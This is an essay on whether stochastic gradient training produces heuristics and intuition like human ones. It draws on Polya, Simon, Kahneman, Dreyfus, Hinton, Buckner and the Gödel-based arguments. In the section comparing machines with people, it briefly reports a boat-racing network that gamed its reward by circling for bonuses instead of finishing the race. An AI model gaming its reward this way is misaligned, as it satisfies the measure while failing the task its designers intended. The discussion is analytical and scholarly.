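# Can stochastic gradient training produce heuristics and intuition, and are they like ours?

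## Heuristics, intuition and stochastic gradient training

A heuristic is a rule or learned tendency for finding good answers with little effort, without a guarantee of success. People use heuristics when a problem has too many possibilities to check. A chess player might consider only three of thirty possible moves, and a mathematician might abandon an approach that feels unpromising. Much of this relies on intuition, which is fast judgement that a person cannot fully explain and that usually comes from long experience. Engineers train nearly all present-day AI systems with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a network to reduce the network's error on a small random batch of examples.

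Can stochastic gradient training produce heuristics and intuition, and if so, do they resemble ours? This question used to be fairly abstract, but it has become concrete now that AI systems prove famous theorems, including some that mathematicians had pursued for decades. The space of possible arguments is far too large to find such proofs by blind search, so something in the system must narrow the search. The question is whether it does this the way a mathematician's judgement does.

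People who discuss the matter defend three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- Training by SGD cannot give rise to the heuristics and intuition with which people solve problems.
- Training does give rise to heuristics, but they differ in kind from human ones.
- Training gives rise to heuristics of the same kind as human ones.

One clear case of a trained system acquiring such a heuristic would refute the claim that this is impossible. It would not settle whether the heuristic is like ours, since two problem-solvers can find the same good move in different ways. The answer may also vary by subject. For example, a network's heuristics could resemble a human's in chess but not in algebra.

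### What people have meant by "heuristic"

The word "heuristic" comes from the Greek *heuriskein*, to find out or discover. Hertwig and Pachur (2015), in *Heuristics, History of*, note that its exact meaning varies across fields. This variation causes much of the dispute over heuristics in AI. Someone who denies that a network has heuristics and someone who finds a dozen in one may only be using the word differently.

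The mathematician George Polya used "heuristic" to mean the study of the methods of discovery. He wanted to revive this old branch of study, and in *How to Solve It* (1945) he offered a list of questions that a stuck student can ask, such as "Have you seen it before?" and "Do you know a related problem?" Suppose the task is to find the sphere that passes through the four corners of a tetrahedron. A student who remembers how to draw the circle through the corners of a triangle will recall that the perpendicular bisectors of the sides meet at the circle's center. The student then tries the planes that bisect the tetrahedron's edges at right angles, and the same method works because these planes meet at the sphere's center.

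Polya also wrote about heuristic reasoning, meaning provisional and merely plausible reasoning on the way to a solution. One of his examples starts from a chance observation: 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100, or 1³ + 2³ + 3³ + 4³ = 10². Is a sum of successive cubes always a square? The first five cases give the squares of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and the gaps between those numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 5. This pattern suggests a more specific guess, that the sum of the first *n* cubes equals (1 + 2 + … + *n*)². This is not yet a proof, but the specific guess is easier to prove than the vague one because it gives the student a formula to check when going from *n* to *n* + 1. Polya thought such reasoning was good in itself, as scaffolding is, and objected only to people who "sell heuristic reasoning for rigorous proof".

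Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the earliest AI programs, needed something more exact than advice, because a computer had to follow it. Their heuristics were guides for search. The best known is means-ends analysis, which, as Hertwig and Pachur describe it, compares the present state of a problem with the goal and works first on the most important difference between them. Suppose the problem is 7*x* + 2 = 3*x* + 10 and the goal is an equation of the form "*x* = a number". A program following this rule would subtract 3*x* from both sides to remove it from the right, subtract 2 to remove it from the left, and divide by the remaining coefficient, 4, to get *x* = 2, without trying numbers one by one. A programmer had to write the rule by hand, though, and this is the main difference between the AI of that period and the networks of today.

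Psychologists use the word "heuristic" for something people do without noticing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied how people judge probabilities and quantities, and found that they often answer a hard question by answering an easier one. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the case of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people give a figure about as impressive as her early reading. They rate her precocity and carry that rating over to the scale of grades. But early reading and grades correlate only weakly, so a good guess would be much nearer the ordinary average. In their original statement, Tversky and Kahneman called such heuristics "quite useful", but added that they sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have since defended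 heuristics more strongly, arguing that frugal ones, in which people decide on a few cues and deliberately ignore the rest, can beat more elaborate methods.

The newest use of "heuristic" comes from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Here a heuristic is a small rule that researchers have located inside a network. It may only raise the score of certain answers when the input shows a certain pattern. A "bag of heuristics" is a large number of such rules that together produce the answer without a single general procedure.

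These heuristics all fit the definition at the start of this section, but they differ greatly. A student who asks one of Polya's questions knows he is asking it and can ask it about any problem. The person who overrates Julie's grades doesn't know that they have substituted one question for another. A pattern rule in a network may apply to only one narrow class of inputs, and nobody knew it was there until a researcher found it. So a network might contain many heuristics in the interpretability researcher's sense and still have none that serves the same purpose as asking "Do you know a related problem?"

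### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon wrote in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If he was right, intuition is not mysterious, and we can usefully discuss whether a machine could have it. He imagines an accomplished cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers at once, and adds that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. On Simon's account, something in the situation acts as a cue that lets her retrieve the answer from memory. We recognise a friend's face in the same way, without being able to list the features we recognise it by.

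Simon modelled this with rules he called productions, which have the form "if this condition holds, then do that". Noticing certain symptoms triggers a diagnosis, which in turn triggers what the doctor remembers about the prognosis and treatment. On this model, an expert's knowledge is something like an encyclopedia with a very good index. Simon thought expertise involved more than recognition, and he saw no conflict between intuition and analysis. A chess master looks ahead a good deal in a tournament, but hardly at all when playing many weaker opponents at once, and still plays only a little worse.

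The evidence behind this account came largely from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found no gross differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they searched. The masters spent their time on better moves. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur (class A) and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces, and then tried to set it up from memory. On the first try the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

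So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that strong players see a position in chunks, familiar groups of pieces that they store as single units. Short-term memory holds only about five units, so a player who remembers twenty or more pieces must be storing four or five in each. The timing of the players' movements fitted this explanation. They put down several related pieces in quick succession, paused for two seconds or more, and then put down another group. In a test with nine new positions, the master recognised four of the games they came from. He placed 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in those positions and 79 per cent in the others, so recognising the game made almost no difference. Evidently he relied on his familiarity with the parts, which recur in games he has never seen.

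Three players is a small sample, and the sharp result for random boards has not fully held up. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes superior memory among experts even for random material from their own field. The test also measures memory, whereas we want to explain how players choose good moves. Chase and Simon connected the two by hypothesizing that the familiar patterns themselves bring good moves to mind. Kahneman and Klein report that Chase and Simon estimated the number of patterns a master knows at 50,000 to 100,000, which strong players need about ten years of serious play to acquire.

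Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to supply valid cues and the learner has had enough practice, with good feedback, to pick them up. Kahneman had spent his career on the failures of intuition and Gary Klein on its successes, for instance among commanders of firefighting crews, but when they set out to map their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. A burning building shows signs before it collapses. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers later drew out the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The stock market doesn't supply such cues, because any public information that could predict a stock's price would already have moved it.

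Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. People cannot tell a skilled intuition from a baseless one by how it feels, and confidence is a poor guide.

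Both conditions concern the learner's surroundings and history, so we can apply them to a network as easily as to a nurse. Go and chess plainly satisfy them. Mathematics satisfies them in part, because a proof checker gives perfect feedback on a finished proof but very little on a half-finished one. However, Kahneman and Klein offer these only as necessary conditions for skill, so a learner could have both and still fail to learn.

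### Why a problem-solver needs pruning

A search tree contains every sequence of steps open to a problem-solver and branches at each choice. If a proof takes ten steps and twenty moves are available at each, there are 20¹⁰ paths, or about ten trillion. A computer that checked a thousand complete paths per second would need more than three hundred years to check them all. If something cut the choice at each step to the three most promising moves, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, and the same computer would finish in about a minute.

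Pruning means leaving branches unexplored because they look unpromising. Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, gives an example with a hundred choices at each of ten steps, which makes 10²⁰ paths. This understates the problem, since a research proof has far more than ten steps. Because the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the proof, faster computers help much less than one might expect. With twenty choices at each step, a machine twenty times as fast can search only one step further in the same time.

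Pruning may cut the branch that leads to the proof. Suppose only one path works, it is ten moves long, and the pruner keeps the right move among its top three nine times out of ten. The chance of keeping the right move at all ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the pruner is right 99 times in a hundred, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. A slightly better sense of which moves are worth trying therefore makes a large difference over a long argument. The chances are usually better in real problems, because a theorem can have many proofs and a searcher can go back and widen the search.

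One judgement is which move to try next, and the other is how good the present position is and whether the current line of attack is making progress. In game-playing systems, engineers train a network to estimate both, and call the estimates the policy and the value respectively. In mathematics, the ability to tell whether an attempt is making progress is a sense of promise. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it a "nose", and has doubted that training will necessarily produce it.

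Even excellent pruning is not enough for some problems. Suppose a solver removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. The solver could try arrangements for a very long time and learn almost nothing from each failure about the rest. But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each, so no arrangement can work. Asvin G. uses the puzzle to argue that pruning helps only among the moves that one's present concepts allow, and that mathematics sometimes requires a new concept in the middle of a problem. A general heuristic, such as looking for a quantity that stays the same when every construction fails, may point the solver in the right direction, but it does not supply the idea of counting colours.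 Asvin G., writing before the proofs of autumn 2026, thought this step was out of reach for the AI systems of the time. Whether or not that judgment has held up, coming up with a new kind of move is a different achievement from choosing well among known ones.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. What it computes depends on its weights, adjustable numbers of which a large language model has many billions. At the start of training the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Engineers then choose a measure of error, draw a small random batch of examples, and change all the weights slightly by this rule:

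new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the batch error

For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the error on the batch would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient, scaled by a small number called the learning rate, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The procedure is "stochastic" because the batch is random, so each step follows only a rough estimate of the best direction for the data as a whole. The process repeats with a new batch each time, often for hundreds of thousands of steps.

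A network with a single weight *w* can illustrate the update rule. Its output is *w* times the input, and the error is the square of the difference between the output and the right answer. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2 and the error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring the weight ever closer to 3. The network comes to triple its input, although the engineer supplied only an example, a measure of error and the update rule.

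The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. If that probability was 1 per cent, the error is about 4.6; at 50 per cent it is about 0.7. The training text includes textbooks, proofs, records of chess games, and arguments between people who are stuck. Anything in the weights that helps predict this text will lower the error, whether it is a fact, a rule of grammar or some feel for where an argument is heading.

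A model trained only to predict text learns only from what people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training adjusts it according to the reward each attempt receives. For a mathematical problem, the reward might be 1 if a proof checker accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the update raises the probability of every step in an attempt that did better than average and lowers the probability of every step in one that did worse. This is crude, because a successful attempt may contain pointless detours, and the update strengthens those too. Over very many attempts, though, useful steps appear in successes more often than detours do, and the difference accumulates. Training still follows a gradient, but the adjustments now improve the reward instead of the predictions.

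AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combines such training with explicit search. As Asvin G. describes it, a trained policy picks the moves worth examining, and a tree search plays out what might follow. The policy stays fixed during a game. Between games, training on the search results improves the policy, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

Nobody writes heuristics into a network's weights the way Newell and Simon's generation wrote means-ends analysis into a program. People do design the network, choose the data and the reward, and in AlphaGo's case they programmed the search procedure. Human text also states many heuristics, perhaps including Polya's list of questions, and a model can learn to reproduce the question "Do you know a related problem?" without being any good at finding one. But if a trained network tends to try promising moves first, that tendency must be a by-product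 of reducing error or earning reward. Its bad habits are by-products too. A shortcut, meaning a cue that gives right answers on the training data but fails when conditions change, can lower the training error as much as a sound heuristic does, and the update rule does not distinguish between them on those data.

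## What would make a machine's heuristics human-like

A trained network's heuristic could resemble a person's in at least four ways:

- It gives the same answers.
- It makes the same mistakes.
- It depends on the same cues and goes through the same steps.
- It extends to new cases in the same way.

Two solvers can give the same answers to some problems while using different methods. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes. He gets 1/4, which is right. The same trick correctly turns 26/65 into 2/5 and 19/95 into 1/5. From these answers alone, a teacher could not tell him from a pupil who divides top and bottom by a common factor. But on 12/24, he strikes out the twos and gets 1/4 instead of 1/2.

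Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered sums by tapping his hoof and convinced many observers that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners moved their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped at that cue. Computer systems can also succeed by using incidental cues. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified skin cancers well from photographs, partly by using the presence of a ruler, which was less common in pictures of harmless tumours.

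People also differ in the cues they use. Two chess players may both want to exchange queens, one because she is a pawn ahead and would like a simple endgame, the other because her king is exposed. If the king were safe, only the first would still want the exchange. Both players are using human heuristics, so a machine should not have to match any particular person's cues to count as human-like.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of shared reasoning than shared right answers are, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. If two pupils write 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, they probably both added the tops and the bottoms, though one may have copied the other. Similarly, language models learn from text full of people's mistakes, so they might reproduce a common error without the reasoning that led people to it.

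### Dreyfus on generalisation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that networks would probably not extend what they learn to new cases as people do. He had long criticised attempts to build intelligence from explicit facts and rules, but he welcomed networks as evidence that a skill does not require a theory of its subject. One of his examples was NETtalk, a network that learned to read printed text aloud. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting weights and found no higher-order features that appeared consistently, so even near-identical networks could give the same answers by different means.

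His argument about generalisation has three premises:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many different generalisations.
2. People's choice among these depends on their bodies, needs and culture.
3. A network without these need not make the same choice.

He concluded that a machine would have to share much of our structure and concerns to generalise as we do, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone could build such a machine.

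Dreyfus illustrated the argument with a story about the army trying to train a network to recognise tanks in a forest. The network did well, even on photographs held out of its training, but failed on new ones taken later. The original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had apparently learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gives no source for the story, and it may be a legend, but the ruler in the skin-cancer photographs is an example of the same problem. He adds that we could call this a failure to generalise, or equally say that the network had been using a different definition of "same type" all along.

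As a matter of logic, many generalisations fit the same examples. If a sequence begins 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16, by doubling, or 14, by the formula *n*² − *n* + 2. People face this problem as much as networks do. More varied examples rule out some of the alternatives, as photographs of tanks on cloudy days would have done, but never all of them. The learner's own tendencies determine which of the remaining generalisations it learns, and gradient descent has some, such as simplicity bias. Engineers can also design a network so that it can only learn certain generalisations. Dreyfus objected that such a network would show only the intelligence its designer had built in for one context.

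Dreyfus supports his claim about bodies, needs and culture with examples, not experiments. He says that our bodies lead us to normally see symmetric objects as similar. We would call a system stupid if it treated mirror images as different but grouped together everything with a bit of red on it. In another example, a baseball manager sends in a substitute batter with a lower average than the man he replaces. The substitute has a better record in day games, like this one, but a worse record against left-handed pitchers, like the one he will face. More statistics will not help the manager decide which fact matters today. This is a good description of the problem any heuristic has to solve. But Dreyfus himself says that the manager has experience, and a network can have plenty of experience too.

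The premise is also more plausible for some subjects than for others. Dreyfus admits that in games the problem itself determines what to reward, and he reports that a backgammon program reached the level of a good tournament player after playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Whether a remark is tactful plainly depends on people's bodies or culture, but which moves win at backgammon does not. Mathematics seems to be somewhere in between, since logic determines whether a proof is correct, but mathematicians' interests determine which theorems are worth proving.

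The last premise is only that a network *need not* generalise as we do, so it may still arrive at our generalisation by another route. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) discusses pictures of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. People call it a cat, while many image-recognition networks of the time called it an elephant. Robert Geirhos and his colleagues trained networks on pictures they had restyled so that texture no longer indicated what the object was, and these networks classified objects by shape without needing bodies. Dreyfus's reply to results of this kind was that the person who selects the examples supplies the intelligence. That is partly fair here, because Geirhos's team knew which generalisation they wanted. But other researchers got a similar change just by adding blur and colour distortions to the training pictures.

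Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may supply some of the background understanding that Dreyfus thought machines would lack. He could object that this understanding is mostly know-how that nobody has written down, but people's writing also shows habits that they never state. In the interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Mounk points out that English speakers say "the little warm red house" and not "the warm little red house", mostly without knowing any rule. ChatGPT gets the order right too, although nobody programmed the rule into it. Other know-how, such as how firmly to grip a wet glass, leaves much less trace in text. Reading about hunger also doesn't make the reader hungry, and Dreyfus thought that our needs and emotions directly give us a sense of what is appropriate. The case that models can get this background from text therefore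 seems strong for judgements that show up in writing, which probably include many mathematical ones, and weak for bodily skills.

Dreyfus also wrongly predicted that neural networks were "merely getting [their] deserved chance to fail". But his argument about likeness does not depend on that prediction, because a very capable network could still respond to unusual cases differently from people.

### Intuition as the strength of networks

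Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, holds nearly the opposite view. He said in his Nobel *Banquet speech* (2024) that the new AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning".

Hinton gave Mounk an example of what he means by intuition. You have to choose between two absurd claims: either all dogs are female and all cats are male, or all dogs are male and all cats are female. Hinton says that most men in "our culture" immediately find the second more natural, though it is less obvious to women. Logic can't explain this. He explains that the word "cat" activates a large set of features in the brain, such as being animate, hairy and domestic, and that "dog" activates another set, which overlaps a good deal with the first. For these men, a cat's features have more in common with a woman's than with a man's, so they answer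 without reasoning. Similar words also correspond to similar patterns of activity in a neural network. Hinton told the science programme StarTalk (2026) that this is why networks could handle analogies, which systems built on logic never managed satisfactorily.

The example supports Dreyfus's premise that such judgements depend on culture, but it weakens his premise that they require a body, because a network could learn the same association from text. If Hinton is right about the brain, people and networks also both compare learned features, which fits Simon's view of intuition as recognition, though the features themselves may differ. It is also unclear whether people and networks learn features in the same way, since Hinton told StarTalk that we don't know how the brain gets the information it needs to strengthen or weaken a connection.

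In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) asks what deep learning would tell us about human learning if it proved to be a good model of it. Associationism is the theory that we learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience, as Pavlov's dog came to connect the bell with food. Many philosophers and psychologists had thought such learning too weak to produce structured thought. Rothschild argues that deep learning has greatly weakened this objection. He also argues that it supports associationism, because one basic method of learning works for vision, language and games, and because that method works through many small corrections of error.

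The resemblance is quite exact in places. An influential theory of conditioning, the Rescorla–Wagner model, uses a rule of this form:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (what happened − what all the cues together predicted)

Suppose a bell already predicts food perfectly, and a trainer starts showing the dog a light along with the bell. The prediction error is zero, so the light gains no associative strength. Similarly, the weight in the one-weight network described earlier stops changing once the output is correct.

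Rothschild stresses that engineers had to find ways of turning very different problems into ones where a network could correct its errors. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, which is little help in judging any particular move. Engineers therefore train a network to estimate each position's value, using its own later estimates as targets. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine signals in mammals' brains track the difference between expected and actual reward, which closely resembles the error the network learns from. This is some evidence that people and networks learn partly in the same way.

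However, two systems can learn by the same method and develop different heuristics. A chess master and a firefighter presumably learn with the same kind of brain, but they develop different heuristics because they have had different experiences. Networks also learn from far more data than people do, and they depend on structures that engineers design, such as the one that makes some image networks process every small patch of a picture in the same way. Rothschild adds that the success of a general learning method does not rule out inborn human tendencies in areas such as number and space. If we have such tendencies, a network without them could learn by much the same rule and still generalise differently.

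### Comparing machines with real people

Any comparison also needs an accurate picture of human thinking. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, argues that critics often compare networks with an idealised person. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Critics who have it treat human ways of doing things as the standard and exaggerate how well people do them.

Buckner disputes the common complaint that networks need far more examples than we do, arguing that we undercount our own. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, not one example, because human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second. The brain also replays memories during sleep, so he thinks tens of thousands of examples would be a fair count. His argument is less convincing for Go. By his figures, AlphaGo played over 100 million games, while its opponent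 Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000, so Lee would have had to replay each of his games about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

Buckner answers another complaint, that nobody can see why a network gave its answer, by pointing out that people's explanations of themselves are unreliable too. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask people to choose an option, distract them, and then hand them a different one. Most people readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch. So we can't find out whether a network uses the same cues as a person simply by asking the person. Buckner does allow that people who think aloud can give useful information about what they are attending to.

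Critics also say that networks exploit the reward instead of solving the problem. OpenAI trained a network on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly and collect bonuses without finishing the race. Buckner compares this with *Fallout 4* players who spend twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earns a little experience. He says we conclude that the designers balanced the game badly, not that these players misunderstood it. The behaviour is similar, but the players could tell us that the game is about something other than statues, while nothing in the boat's behaviour suggests that the network represented the race as having any purpose beyond points.

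Buckner argues that we cannot infer a deep difference between networks and people from a flaw they share. He does not claim to have shown that networks think as we do. His argument leaves open whether networks have flaws that we lack, and he sets aside language, causal reasoning and transfer to very different tasks.

*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) warns against fighting one bias by entrenching another, and quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". A test designed for people can overstate a machine's abilities. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* notes that medical licensing exams and IQ tests may rest on assumptions that do not hold for systems with an unusual capacity for memorisation.

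### Performance and competence

Firestone suggests making comparisons fairer by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when we ask it to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, as though surprised.

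Sometimes the difference remains after we remove such obstacles. To test whether chimpanzees fail to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

When comparing machines with people, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or fitting the task to each. For example, some image networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "none of these". In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people given the same restriction agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. A machine's strange answer may therefore result from how the task is set up.

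In another case, a network behaved like people overall but relied on different cues. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. A network's accuracy also collapsed suddenly when researchers used patches selected by testing the network. Networks' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually in another team's work, which used patches selected by testing people. The network and the people found different parts of the picture informative.

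Buckner's reservation about this approach is that people can define a competence differently and then mistake a disagreement about definitions for one about facts. The pupil who strikes out digits is competent if the skill is getting 16/64 right, but not if it is simplifying fractions. Before testing a machine, we have to say which new cases it ought to handle.

Firestone thinks that people and machines still differ, even when tested fairly, in judging whether two shapes are the same. In 2018, Kim and colleagues reported training nine image networks on simple visual relations. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance on same-or-different problems. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Eyesight could not explain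 the gap, and people and networks had the same two possible answers. This result is about a particular design from 2018 and does not show what later networks can do. It also does not show that a learner needs a human body or human culture to acquire the idea of sameness, because ducklings, pigeons and insects can solve problems of this kind.

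## Arguments that trained systems can never acquire human intuition

Dreyfus thought it very unlikely that anyone could build a machine that generalises as people do. Other critics have argued that it is impossible, or practically impossible. If one of them is right, better training methods and more data will not help. But their arguments are mostly about the human mind as a whole, so even a sound one might not rule out a network learning which moves are worth trying.

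### The argument from complex systems

*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) distinguishes logic systems from complex systems. A working steam engine is a logic system. An engineer can list the quantities that matter, such as boiler pressure, and the list stays the same wherever the engine runs. The children in a school playground form a complex system. They come and go, they learn new games, and their patterns of behaviour can change at any moment for any number of reasons, so even long observation never provides a reliable sample of what they will do in the future. Weather, conversations and all living things are also complex systems.

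The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act intelligently in the world, a machine must deal with surroundings that complex systems produce.
2. A machine is a logic system, and engineers can build one for this purpose only if they have a mathematical model of those surroundings.
3. No mathematical model captures a complex system well enough, whether engineers write it by hand or fit it to data.
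4. So no machine can have human intelligence, or even the intelligence of an insect.

The third premise covers networks trained by SGD. These networks learn from a sample, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that a sample from a complex system is never representative. They imagine a self-driving car that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. Its training data may contain nothing like this. They also doubt that engineers could avoid the problem by letting intelligence evolve inside a computer, because nobody knows how to reproduce the pressures under which animals evolved.

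Landgrebe and Smith applied the same reasoning to conversation. They wrote that a system trained on recorded conversations would soon fail, and in ways that no person would. This prediction has held up poorly. ChatGPT came out a year later, and people now have long, unscripted conversations with such systems. Language models still make some mistakes that a person wouldn't, but that is a much weaker claim than theirs.

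Whether a model is good enough also depends on what it is used for. Weather forecasts, one of their own examples of a failing model, are never accurate over longer periods, but tomorrow's forecast is often accurate enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, develops this kind of objection. He first restates the reasoning as what he calls the Coping Argument, which is about human brains:

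1. Computers cannot adequately model some complex systems.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if they adequately model some of these systems, namely ones in our own environment.
4. So our brains are not computers.

He accepts the first premise for the sake of argument, though he points out that approximate models can be very good. No exact formula describes how several bodies move under one another's gravity, yet NASA hit an asteroid seven million miles away and changed its course.

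His main objection is that "cope" has two meanings. It could mean doing as well as someone who had an adequate model of the weather, the stock market and other people. We do not cope in that sense. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the market. Or it could mean getting by as we actually do, with rules of thumb that have worked so far. We do cope in that sense, but then the third premise is false, or at least unsupported, because a computer can also follow a rule of thumb without an adequate model of the weather.

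This reply applies directly to heuristics, which people rely on because they lack a complete model of the situation. So the complexity of the world is a reason for a problem-solver to have heuristics, and it gives us no reason to think a machine can't have them.

In a later book, Landgrebe and Smith added that the brain is itself a complex system, so no computer could copy it. Jonathan Simon answers that copying a particular brain is different from building another thing of the same kind. Forecasters cannot say days ahead which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a typical one. He also compares machine intelligence with the SP-1200, a drum machine of the 1980s. It could not reproduce all the fine timing of a human drummer, but people made real music with it. Similarly, a program might be unable to predict which lemma a certain mathematician will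 try next and still be good at choosing lemmas. Simon claims only that the argument fails to rule out human-level machine intelligence, not that he has proved it possible.

The computer scientist Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two claims:

- Epistemic Cannot: we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
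- Logical Cannot: there cannot be such a method.

Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith need the Logical Cannot, but that their evidence supports only the Epistemic one. He contrasts their case with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof supposes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction, so no future discovery can overturn it. Landgrebe and Smith claim an impossibility of this kind, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. They rely partly on the opinion of great physicists that no one will ever develop the necessary mathematics. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

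Rapaport also denies that a machine needs a perfect model. People have to act on incomplete models, since anyone who attended to everything could not act. A self-driving car might cause some new kinds of accident and still be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents overall. Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that their argument requires perfection, and say that we cannot model complex systems at any level of exactness. But this is hard to reconcile with weather forecasts, which are useful even though they model a complex system imperfectly.

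Rapaport thinks that language models only seem to understand, and that a generally intelligent machine would need to combine them with other methods. His reply therefore supports machine intelligence in general more than it supports SGD. Even so, a trained network could supply the heuristics in such a combination, as the policy network does in AlphaGo.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that we can build very useful "narrow AI" for specific problems. Mathematics seems a good candidate, because its rules of inference do not change. Mathematicians introduce new concepts, but a proof checker applies the same rules to new definitions. So Landgrebe and Smith's argument is much weaker against heuristics for finding proofs than against a self-driving car in heavy traffic.

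### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in books published in 1989 and 1994. Both held that mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer could do. The argument still has supporters. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) lists it among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a kind of computer.

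The argument rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check any proof. Let F be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G".

G amounts to the claim that F does not prove G. If F did prove G, it would be strong enough to verify that proof, so it would also prove "F proves G", which contradicts G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

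Lucas and Penrose turn this into an argument about people:

1. Suppose a computer program could do everything that human mathematical insight can. Then some consistent formal system F would prove every mathematical truth that we can come to know.
2. F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G.
3. We can come to know that G is true.
4. So we can know something that F cannot prove, and no program can do everything that mathematical insight can.

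The usual objection is to the third premise, which Jonathan Simon also calls problematic. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. F can normally prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, we would have to know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to capture all of our mathematical ability, this means knowing that our own mathematical thinking is free of contradictions, and we don't know that. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic and believed in it until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from his axioms.

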